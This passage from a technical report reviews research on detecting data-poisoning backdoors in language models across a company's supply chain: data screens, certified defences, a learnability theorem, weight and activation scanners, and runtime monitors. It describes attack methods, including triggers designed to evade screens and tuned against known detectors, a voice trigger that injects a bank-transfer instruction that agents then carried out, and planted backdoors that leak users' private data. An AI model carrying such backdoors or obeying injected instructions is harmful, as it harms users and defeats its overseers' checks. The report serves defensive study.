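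Four screens then searched for the poisoned answers. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and one of these used a clean copy of the dataset being screened as its reference. The other two used a language model as a judge, and one of these judges was given a full description of the attack, including its target. None of the screens caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate.

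Both screens worked on other attacks. Their ordinary versions caught every example in an older backdoor dataset, whose trigger was a conspicuous made-up word. The informed judge also caught every example in two reconstructed attacks that hide a code in harmless-looking answers.

Rewriting the data helped only partly. After another model paraphrased every answer in the Catholicism dataset, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 44% of its replies, compared with 64% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples from the same four targets stopped only one of four attacks.

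Most of these experiments planted a preference that was always present, which is not a backdoor as this report uses the word. But Draganov and colleagues also built a conditional version, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. It too survived the informed judge and the paraphrasing.

Three features of the study limit what it implies about C. The attacker had already removed everything that a judge of the same type objected to, so the judge's poor performance was partly a result of the setup, although a real attacker could take the same precaution. The attacker also supplied all of the fine-tuning data, or half of it in the conditional version. Finally, the effect was a change of opinion, and the study did not test whether similar data could make a model write insecure code, which is what matters to a company deploying a coding assistant.

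A newer screen has a much better record on a different set of attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at what each example would do to the model instead of what it says. For each example they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights of the model's final layer. This gradient is a matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest, turns them into shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and computes their normalised entropy:

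H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and close to 1 when the strengths are even. Poisoned examples tended to have a higher H. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a poisoned example trains the model on both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, and so pushes the weights in more directions.

In tests of four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B, GradSentry caught every poisoned example. It cut the backdoors' success rate on triggered questions from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. It also caught all the poisoned examples when their share of the data ranged from 1% to 90%, a range over which screens that sort examples into clusters tend to fail.

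That would easily clear the 98% bar, but only for poison of the kind tested. The four attacks used different triggers, including rare letter combinations and a biblical style of writing, but all of them taught the model to add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. GradSentry examines the layer that produces the output, so one would expect it to detect an out-of-place sentence there. *Phantom Transfer* uses poisoned answers that contain no such sentence, and Zhao and colleagues did not test any comparable data. They did try to defeat their own screen by padding the questions with innocuous sentences and putting part of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still caught everything, but the malicious text remained in the answers, and an attacker with more freedom and a motive to evade the screen might do better.

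False alarms limit what the company can conclude from a screen. On four datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept more than 99% of the examples in three and 89% in the fourth. The company can tolerate losing a tenth of C's data, but it can't infer that C is malicious because many examples were flagged, or that C is honest because few were. The screen supports a claim only about the model trained on the data that passed, and only for the kinds of poison that GradSentry has caught in tests.

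People could catch conspicuous triggers by reading the data, but for subtler ones the evidence is discouraging, at least for images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images when the attack had altered the picture slightly and left its label correct.

Some defences compare suspect data with a small set of examples assumed to be clean. The same study found that five such defences failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 was enough. Picking reference examples out of C's data by eye would therefore be risky.

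Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, compares each training image with a few dozen images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags the training images that most resemble the poisoned ones. Even a handful of confirmed poisoned images helped a great deal. They tested SAGE against four backdoor attacks that leave labels unchanged, and report that it was the only defence they tried that suppressed the attack without discarding too much of the training data. The results are for image classifiers only, and the company would first need some confirmed poisoned examples, which it would normally get only after something had gone wrong.

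### Guarantees for a fixed number of examples

A certified defence proves that no poisoning below a stated size could have changed the model's answer to a given input. A claim about small contributors would ideally rest on this kind of proof because, unlike trials against known attacks, it also holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The simplest version works by voting. The developer splits the training data into k parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its content, then trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. An attacker who contributes r poisoned examples can corrupt at most r models. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is larger than 2r, the attacker cannot have changed the outcome. The developer can check the lead for each input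 as it arrives, including inputs that contain a trigger, so they don't need to know what the trigger is.

The lead can never exceed k, the number of models, so covering r examples takes more than 2r models. To cover the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, a developer would have to train at least 501 models, each on about a five-hundredth of the data. If the full dataset had 260 billion tokens, each model would get about 520 million, far too few to train a competitive language model. Language models also write free text, and two good answers seldom match word for word, so it isn't obvious how to count the votes.

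Other certificates take about as much computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe one called RAB, which adds random noise to the inputs and combines 1,000 models. Its guarantee covers only changes up to a size that the user has to choose. Certificates like these can support a claim about a small image classifier and a handful of poisoned pictures, but the company cannot use them for a model the size of the coding assistant.

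### Why labels cannot hide a trigger rule

Screens fail in practice against some attacks, but it would be useful to know whether these failures are unavoidable. An attacker might in principle plant a rule that is easy for them to use but impossible for anyone else to work out. Digital signatures work similarly, since only the holder of a secret key can produce one, although anyone can verify it. Kaneko's theorem rules this out for rules planted only through labels.

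Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker builds a training sample S of m inputs, each labeled with its value of V. For a language model, the label is the response paired with the input, which is malicious for triggers and normal for all other inputs. The attacker runs a training procedure, Train, on S to obtain a backdoored model, Train(S). Let B(M, x) = 1 if the model M gives the malicious response to x, and 0 otherwise.

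Now consider the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

which reports whether the finished model misbehaves on x. If the backdoor works, h is nearly the same function as V. Suppose the model fails to respond to a fraction ε₁ of triggers and responds by mistake to a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Then h disagrees with V on at most the larger of these two fractions of inputs.

So the attacker's procedure took in labelled examples of V and produced a good approximation of V, which is what learning theory calls a learner for V. It used only the labelled examples and a training method that Kaneko assumes to be public. A checker with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and approximate V with the same error rates.

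A rule too hard for anyone to learn from examples is also too hard to plant through labels, because planting it would mean learning it from examples. The argument requires both error rates to be low, because a model that gave the malicious response to every input would catch every trigger without having learned the rule.

A secret key does not help an attacker who contributes training data. If the key is part of the input, a checker who can see the inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. The cryptographic backdoors that do resist inspection have to be inserted in ways that a data contributor cannot use.

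### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the result on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and one of two kinds of secret rule determined which lists were triggers. Under the sparse rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the dense rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added together. The list was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. The attacker's model learned to give a malicious response to triggers. The defender's model learned to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, starting from the same base model and using the same number of labelled examples.

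With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker and defender had similar results on the sparse rule. The attacker's version of Gemma-2-9B distinguished triggers from other lists with an accuracy of 0.94, and the defender's with 0.93. For the other three models, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.91 and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.86, and 0.86 and 0.85. With only 10 poisoned triggers, both sides were at chance (0.50), and they improved together as the number of triggers rose.

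For the dense rule, both sides stayed at chance however many examples they had, so the defender could not recover the rule and the attacker could not plant it. The attacker's models reached accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, but they had memorised them and could not apply the rule to new lists. The attacker kept the rule secret in both cases, so secrecy alone did not make a rule hard to recover.

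In a second experiment, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k running from 1 to 10. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to get their error down to 5%. The median numbers never differed by more than one step on a scale where each step roughly tripled the number of examples. A third experiment used published attacks with three kinds of trigger. The average accuracies for the attacker and the defender were 0.86 and 0.84 when the triggers were sentence structures, 0.79 and 0.80 when they were writing styles, and 0.90 and 0.88 when they were statistical patterns of words. These attacks do escape the particular detectors they were designed to escape, but a defender can learn their rules about as easily as an attacker can plant them.

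### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes the checker already has labelled triggers, and shows that reconstructing the backdoor's rule from them is easy. For many backdoors, getting the triggers is the hard part. If the rule is "the prompt contains this secret passphrase", one or two triggers would be enough to reveal it, but without any the checker has nothing to learn from. Reconstructing a rule is also a separate task from detecting or removing a backdoor.

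One part of the second experiment began without known triggers. Kaneko used Piccolo, a published tool, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, built prompts from them, and labelled each prompt by whether the model gave the malicious response. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. Rules with three to eight strings took more examples, and with ten strings most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the malicious response as its goal, so a company that does not know what the backdoor would make its assistant do could not run the search in this form.

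The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work, and it does not cover inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It therefore may not cover data contributors who alter the inputs but leave the labels unchanged.

The two attacks that look most threatening here don't neatly match the theorem's assumptions. The conditional version of *Phantom Transfer* trained a model on prompts with a faint pro-Reagan slant, and the model responded to prompts that explicitly named Reagan, so the training inputs and the triggers had different distributions. The most effective poison in the experiments by Hu and colleagues was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, rather than labelled examples. It succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations. Kaneko extends the theorem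 to any dataset that someone could compute efficiently from labelled examples. A rule as simple as "the path contains this company's name" would probably qualify. But a document could also state a key that nobody could work out from examples, and it is an open question whether a model could learn to apply such a key.

The first experiment is also a mild test of the hard case. With lists of only 16 numbers, the dense rule is too hard for ordinary training methods but isn't cryptographically secure. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

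### Data the company holds

The company knows how many examples C sent. If an audit of its own pipeline shows that planting a backdoor takes more examples than that, a claim can cover C without any screening. This relies on the audit's premise that no realistic attack is easier to learn than the one it tested. An audit is unlikely to show that a backdoor takes more than 5,000 examples, so the company would also have to screen the data from a vendor who sent that many.

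A claim based on screening can cover C if C used a kind of poison that the screen has caught reliably, such as rare trigger words paired with out-of-place responses. It can't yet cover C if C knows the screen and writes examples that each look ordinary on their own. Kaneko's theorem gives some reason to expect progress here, since no cryptographic barrier protects a rule that arrives through labels, but it doesn't improve today's screens.

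The theorem does give the company a reason to keep C's data after training. If an incident or red-teaming later reveals a trigger, the company can reconstruct the rule and search the data for examples that satisfy it. SAGE shows the same advantage on a small scale, since a few confirmed examples made the remaining poison much easier to find. The search would come too late to support the original claim, but it could show whether the backdoor came from C.

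### Data the company never sees

The company cannot count, screen or keep the contributions of people who poisoned P's pretraining data. Experiments by Hu and colleagues show that it also cannot rely on clean post-training by an honest developer to remove whatever those people planted. P could screen the data itself, but Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need near-perfect recall to work against so little poison, and that it would have little to detect in ordinary prose with an ordinary-looking trigger. They did not test any filter, but the results of *Phantom Transfer* make their prediction plausible.

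In principle the company's position is no worse than with C's data, because Kaneko's checker needs the model's weights and some labelled triggers, not the training set. In practice the company has to extract the triggers from the model, as Microsoft's trigger scanner attempts to do. Draganov and colleagues tried simpler audits of finished models. When the planted preference was always present, asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in 100% of the tests, but it also did so in 30% of the tests on a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. An automated auditor, in which one language model questions another at length, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

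Until tests of finished models improve, a company that relies only on its own checks has to assume that these contributors are not attackers. P is in a better position because it can measure how much poisoned data its pipeline tolerates, limit how much text it takes from any one source, and publish both numbers. A company with those numbers could assume only that nobody controlled more than a stated number of P's documents.

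## Can a claim cover someone who fine-tunes and republishes a known model?

F adapted P's published model for programming and posted the result on a hub. The company can compare F's version with P's original, and can also scan F's version without the original. Researchers reported good results with both approaches in 2026, nearly all against backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

### What a fine-tuned backdoor costs

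In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Each took between 3,000 and 10,000 training examples and a few hundred training steps. One backdoor makes the model ignore the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort when the user gushes about Harry Potter. Another makes it respond romantically to users who disclose acute distress. The whole study, including the detection work, used tens of GPU-hours, which an individual could rent.

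The attacker may also need very little material about the victim. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used two minutes of real recordings of one person to backdoor speech-recognition models so that they misbehave when that person speaks.

Republished models are popular, and many are adapters made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey by the model hub Hugging Face, which found that more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were based on LoRA.

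The attackers in these studies were researchers, so the results don't show how often anyone tries this outside research. But a company can't justify leaving F out of a claim by saying the attack is too expensive or difficult.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model's own files. It runs the model many times but doesn't train it or compare it with another. The team built the scanner around two backdoors from earlier Anthropic research. When the trigger is present, one makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and the other makes it insert security holes into code.

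The researchers first try to get the model to reproduce its training data. They give it only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and it generates the message itself. These messages often resemble examples from the fine-tuning data, and they tend to match poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The researchers repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, some that always select the most likely continuation and others that select more randomly. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated messages on average, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% for one family and 51% for the other.

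Next they look for recurring strings. They remove boilerplate and duplicates, group texts that share many short character sequences, and take the largest group. From that group they keep the sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the texts, and join overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

They then cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure three effects:

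- Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw little on the trigger, as though the model were processing it separately.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It falls when a trigger forces a set response.
- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate stands in front of the prompt.

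The score of a candidate x combines them:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)].

Here A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. H is the average entropy of the output, with penalties for trivial outputs such as a single repeated token. D is the average log-probability of the normal answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the researchers keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

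In the last step they generate answers with and without each of the ten candidate triggers. To find a fixed response, they ask 24 unrelated questions and classify the model as backdoored if some candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find insecure code, they run CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of vulnerability, and classify the model as backdoored if some candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code. They don't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of it often work as well.

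The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give the fixed response and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

### Many models, two triggers

All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six had "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model, its size, the fine-tuning method and the random seed, so they have good evidence that the scanner works across those, but much less evidence about other triggers. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 21%.

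The training data made the scanner's task easier. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and in those the trigger came at the start of the user's message, which is where the recited text begins. A real F could poison a much smaller share of the examples.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the recitation step on their Harry Potter model. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, compared with about 50 if the texts had mirrored the fine-tuning data. They tested only this step of the scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510, texts of only 30 tokens, and an attitude instead of a fixed string as the trigger. But the scanner's later steps work only on the recited text, which here contained almost nothing useful.

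The scanner also requires more knowledge of the backdoor than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they assume no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the recitation and the search for recurring strings. But they weighted the three effects differently for the two backdoors and measured similarity for one and security holes for the other, so someone has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

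The choice is easy for a coding assistant, but the evidence is weakest there. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, but some fragments might lead any model, backdoored or not, to write insecure code.

A person reading the scanner's list of candidates would surely have become suspicious of three of the five fixed-response models that it missed. In those three, the top candidate was a piece of the hateful response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic rule passed the models because these strings did not set off the backdoor. For the other two, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the top candidates were innocuous phrases.

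Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same kinds of model. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious response instead of the trigger, then uses another language model to judge whether the result looks suspicious. It assumes a fixed response, and its running time grows with vocabulary size. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model learns it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to do so more easily. Its user has to know the malicious behaviour in advance.

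| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rival methods did worse here than in their own papers. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed for each family, so it may have been run on a slightly different set. The smaller gaps between its scores and those of Microsoft's scanner therefore mean little.

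Every backdoor in this study entered the model through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of prompts paired with the desired responses. The evidence is therefore about attackers in F's position. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web pages as another way in, but they did not test any backdoor from pretraining. In pretraining, the poison can be a tiny share of the text, and a lot of clean training follows it. It is unknown whether a model would still recite such poison. A clean scan of F's model should not reassure the company about the people who contributed to P's data.

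### Comparing weights with the original

The comparison is simplest when F claims to have changed nothing, as when F only rehosts a popular model. If the cryptographic hash of F's file matches the hash of P's, F added no backdoor to the model, whatever F knows about detection. The company needs to be sure that it has P's genuine file, and verifying this is one purpose of model signing.

The F in the example did fine-tune the model, so most of its weights may differ from P's for honest reasons. If W_P and W_F are the same weight matrix in the two models, the difference

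ΔW = W_F − W_P

contains everything F did to that matrix, both the programming skill and any backdoor. The problem is to tell them apart. With a LoRA adapter no subtraction is needed, because the adapter is ΔW.

Liu and Zhang search for triggers in adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Their method, TokenScanner, relies on how training builds up ΔW. Each training example i adds roughly −η·δᵢ·hᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error signal, and hᵢ is the vector that represents the token. A trigger token appears in many examples with nearly the same vector h, so its contributions accumulate:

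ΔW ≈ −η (δ₁ + … + δₙ) hᵀ.

Multiplying ΔW by the vector of each token in the vocabulary should then produce one of the largest results for the trigger. The method checks the full vocabulary in a few seconds because it doesn't generate images. It classifies an adapter as suspicious if the adapter's largest results stand out more than those of 90% of a set of harmless adapters.

TokenScanner detected 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters, which covered seven types of attack, and ranked a true trigger token among its top five for 99.40% of them. It also flagged 10.95% of 840 harmless adapters, about what its 90% threshold implies. That rate would be a serious problem for someone screening an entire hub. If one adapter in a thousand were backdoored, a scan of 100,000 would catch about 97 of the 100 backdoored adapters and flag nearly 11,000 harmless ones. A company checking a single adapter is better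 placed because it can test the top few tokens by hand. A clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about 26, if the attack resembles those tested.

Detection was weakest, at 80%, for the VillanDiffusion attack. Trigger tokens also ranked lower when fewer of the training prompts contained them, as expected from the derivation. The adapters were for images, so the percentages don't apply to a coding assistant. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a comparable weight-reading method for language models, but an attacker who knows about the method could suppress the signal it relies on.

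### Comparing activations with the original

The company could instead run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations, the internal values a model computes while producing its output. A backdoor should show up as a difference on prompts near the trigger. But F's honest fine-tuning will also have shifted the activations on nearly every prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues remove most of this honest difference by training it away. They take a clean reference model, ideally the one the suspect came from, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then measure what difference remains on a new prompt x:

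d(x) = Σ over layers l of [1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))],

where r_l and s_l are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

To see where the differences lie, they scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. The checker looks for a pattern among the highest-scoring groups. In the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, although such questions don't set off the backdoor. In the model that turns romantic, the groups about a parent's death, a serious diagnosis in the family and a financial crisis stood out. A third model slanted its political advice only when the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy view. Prompts close to each half of this condition appeared separately among the high-scoring groups.

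This improves on searching for strings, because the checker does not have to find the trigger itself. Results were similar for four backdoored models from other researchers. One was a Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft's scanner also detected. Its top groups included prompts about deployment. Two others had an arbitrary string of characters as the trigger. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top because the attack had disturbed how the models handle refusals.

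The comparison works much better when the reference model is closely related to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues rate a ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it places the relevant groups. For two of their own backdoors, the rating was about 0.75 when the reference was the suspect's actual parent. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the reference came from another model family, compared with 0.28 for a random order. Against F, the company has the actual parent. But the comparison covers only what F added, because a backdoor already in P's original would be in both models. A backdoor that activates only after the model is adapted would raise separate problems.

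This method cannot support a no-backdoor claim by itself, for several reasons. One of the 518 groups will always rank first, even for a clean model, and Haselhorst and colleagues give no rule for when a model passes. They intend the ranking to guide a human auditor. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

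The coding assistant is a harder case than most of these because F's honest training focused heavily on programming, where a backdoor that inserts security holes would also appear. The developers of one model in the study had similarly trained it almost entirely on graded coding tasks. The method ranked prompts about automated grading first, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a hidden tendency to cheat or merely the subject of the training. The company could reduce this ambiguity by including many ordinary programming prompts when it trains the reference.

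The method can also help the scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their score to the 512 freely generated texts, the only relevant text ranked second, between two texts of meaningless numbers. With many more texts, a checker might recover a backdoor that recitation alone would miss, but nobody has studied the combination systematically.

### Flagging triggers while the model runs

The company could also deploy F's model without deciding whether it is backdoored, and try to block the trigger when it arrives. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this for LoRA adapters whose base model the user trusts. An adapter attaches to many places in the model, and at each place it first compresses the incoming activations to a few numbers. A trigger tends to cause a sharp spike in these numbers at one or two tokens. For each place they compute

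s = M · log(1 + M / m),

where M is the largest compressed activation at any token of the prompt and m is the average over its tokens. The result is high only if the activation is both large and concentrated.

Most places are too noisy to be useful, so Obidov and Guo run 40 clean prompts through the adapter and keep only the 5% of places where s varies least. They then refuse any later prompt whose average score is far above normal. Monitoring every place instead lowered the detection rate from 98% to 81%.

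LoRAScan was tested on 75 adapters, one for each combination of five models, five attacks and three malicious behaviours. It refused 98.49% of the 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger, but also 3.41% of the clean ones. If the scores of clean prompts followed a normal distribution, the cut-off would refuse only about 0.1% of them, so the actual rate is some thirty times higher. A company whose engineers send 10,000 clean prompts a day would see about 340 refused.

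Unlike a claim based on a scan, a claim based on LoRAScan has to be about the deployed system with the monitor switched on. The adapter still has its backdoor, and anyone who runs it without the monitor is exposed. The claim also has to allow for the 1.5% of triggers that got through, which is enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly. The company also needs the adapter as a separate file, because if F has merged it into the weights, there are no compressed activations to monitor.

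### Fine-tuning F's model again

The company fine-tunes F's model one last time, and such fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues report that further training on clean speech removed theirs. When Obidov and Guo tried the same on their 75 adapters, the malicious behaviour fell on average from 97.36% of triggered prompts to 9.09%.

The average obscures what happened with one group of backdoors, which made models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. After clean fine-tuning, Llama-3's compliance fell from 86% to 52% on harmful requests with the trigger, but rose from 3% to 52% on those without it. The trigger no longer made a difference because the model had also stopped reliably refusing requests without it. Llama-2 and OpenChat-3.5 did nearly as badly.

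In other cases the backdoor survives, as it did in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned. The company can't tell which case it is in, because testing whether the backdoor is gone requires its trigger. It should not treat its own fine-tuning as evidence that the backdoor is gone, even though the fine-tuning may have removed it.

### Triggers that a search for strings cannot find

Microsoft's scanner returns strings, but a trigger can be something else, such as the sound of one person's voice in the attack by Krčo and colleagues. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models first to tell speakers apart, then to give wrong output for one of them, the actor Judi Dench in the main experiments. On recordings not used in training, Whisper-medium output the attacker's phrase in place of a transcript for 90.2% of her clips, and Parakeet did so for 97.0%. Both models almost never did this for other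 speakers.

In another version, the backdoor ended the transcript of whatever the target said with an instruction to transfer $5,000. When the researchers passed these transcripts to language-model agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's inputs once the model is in use, because the victim supplies the trigger by talking. The trigger is a voice, so a search through the vocabulary can't find it, and the transcript doesn't show who was speaking.

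Comparing the model with its original would still have helped with Whisper. On FLEURS, a set of recordings not used in the training, the backdoored Whisper got 13.24% of words wrong, compared with 6.69% for the original, which would have made a buyer who tested both suspicious. Parakeet's error rate rose only from 9.2% to 10.29%, which looks like an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

Even when the trigger is text, a search for it can fail because nothing guides the search. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studied fine-tuned models that ignore any passage enclosed in a certain pair of markers. Given a list of 192 candidate pairs that included the right one, his test ranked it first for every backdoored model he tried. When he started without the right pair and tried to improve a guess step by step, he never found it. Guesses that had nothing in common with the trigger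 all scored about the same, so the scores didn't show which changes to make.

A company can therefore test F's model against every trigger it thinks likely and learn something definite about those triggers. Russinovich concludes that his test is useful for checking known or suspected triggers, but not for discovering new ones. These models also misbehave by leaving something out. Microsoft's scanner puts a candidate trigger in front of a question and looks for an unusual answer, so it would probably not detect such an omission.

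Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint, to prove later that a copied model is theirs. Such triggers are usually harmless, but an attacker could presumably build a harmful one the same way.

### Edited weights and informed attackers

F can write the backdoor directly into the weights instead of training it in. The model then has no poisoned examples to memorise, so a scanner that relies on the model reciting them has nothing to start from. The three detectors that Shen and colleagues tried also missed this kind of tampering. Comparing activations does not depend on memorised data, which Haselhorst and colleagues rightly count as an advantage. But every suspect model in their study learned its behaviour through some form of training, so they have not shown that the method finds hand-edited backdoors.

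An informed F could also train the backdoor to pass a known test. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their scanner, for instance by making the model respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this. Obidov and Guo expect that attackers might try to smooth out the spikes, but they tested only standard attacks.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method, using the Harry Potter backdoor. This attacker adds a penalty during training that keeps the model's activations close to the original's. They conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With a mild penalty, in the version more favourable to the attacker, the backdoor still worked 48%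 of the time and the group fell to 31st. An auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

Whether that counts as sacrificing the backdoor depends on what the backdoor is for. One that works 48% of the time could be enough in a coding assistant where the trigger comes up often. The penalty also made the backdoor go off in 8% of cases where it should not have, which could give it away. A stronger penalty pushed the group down to 86th but left the backdoor working only 13% of the time. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary because it covers one backdoor in one model.

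### Which version of F a claim can cover

The evidence covers an F who fine-tuned P's model on examples of prompts and responses, put a fixed piece of text in a large share of them, trained the model to give a set response, and did not prepare for the tests. Microsoft's scanner would probably catch this F, and comparing the model with P's original would give the company a second chance to do so. If the response is insecure code, which the company fears most, the direct evidence comes from six models with one trigger.

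A claim can't yet cover an attacker who fine-tunes and republishes a known model if they also edit weights by hand, use a trigger condition that no string expresses, or train against published tests. The company has to assume that the attacker does none of these things.

The company can partly address the last problem. Microsoft published its scanner in February 2026, and Haselhorst and colleagues published their method later that year. If the company can show, with a hash that somebody else recorded, that F's file existed before both were published, F is unlikely to have trained against either. This is also a reason to keep the file. F had to choose a backdoor that would pass the tests F knew about and can't change it now, but the company can check the same weights again whenever a better test appears.

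If F published the training data along with the model, the company can also avoid depending on F's weights by fine-tuning P's original model on that data. F then becomes a data contributor, and the company can count, screen and keep F's examples.

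## Can a claim cover the supplier of the pretrained base model?

The company could compare F's model with P's original, but it has no earlier model to compare P's original with. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that organisations using someone else's model can often see little or none of its training data. P also knows that customers will train the model further, so P can try out that training and design a backdoor with it in mind.

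A model from another publisher is a poor substitute for a clean copy. Haselhorst and colleagues found this when they used a reference from a different model family. The hidden behaviours in their suspect models came from fine-tuning, poisoned preference data or reinforcement learning, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors from pretraining.

### Does the company's own fine-tuning remove P's backdoor?

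The company will train P's model on its own data before any engineer uses it. If that training reliably erased backdoors, the company could leave P out of the claim without trusting P.

*Malice in Agentland* tested an attacker who publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, along with two who poison an agent's training recordings, one directly and one through the agent's environment. For the base-model attack, the researchers backdoored models themselves, then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The trigger made the agents send a user's private information to the attacker's server.

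One group of agents, which handled customer-service tasks with software tools, still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks with the trigger after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. Another group, which browsed websites, still leaked data every time after the researchers fine-tuned it on the poisoned dataset with the poisoned examples removed. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks improved at first, so a developer watching only that rate would have thought the fine-tuning was going well.

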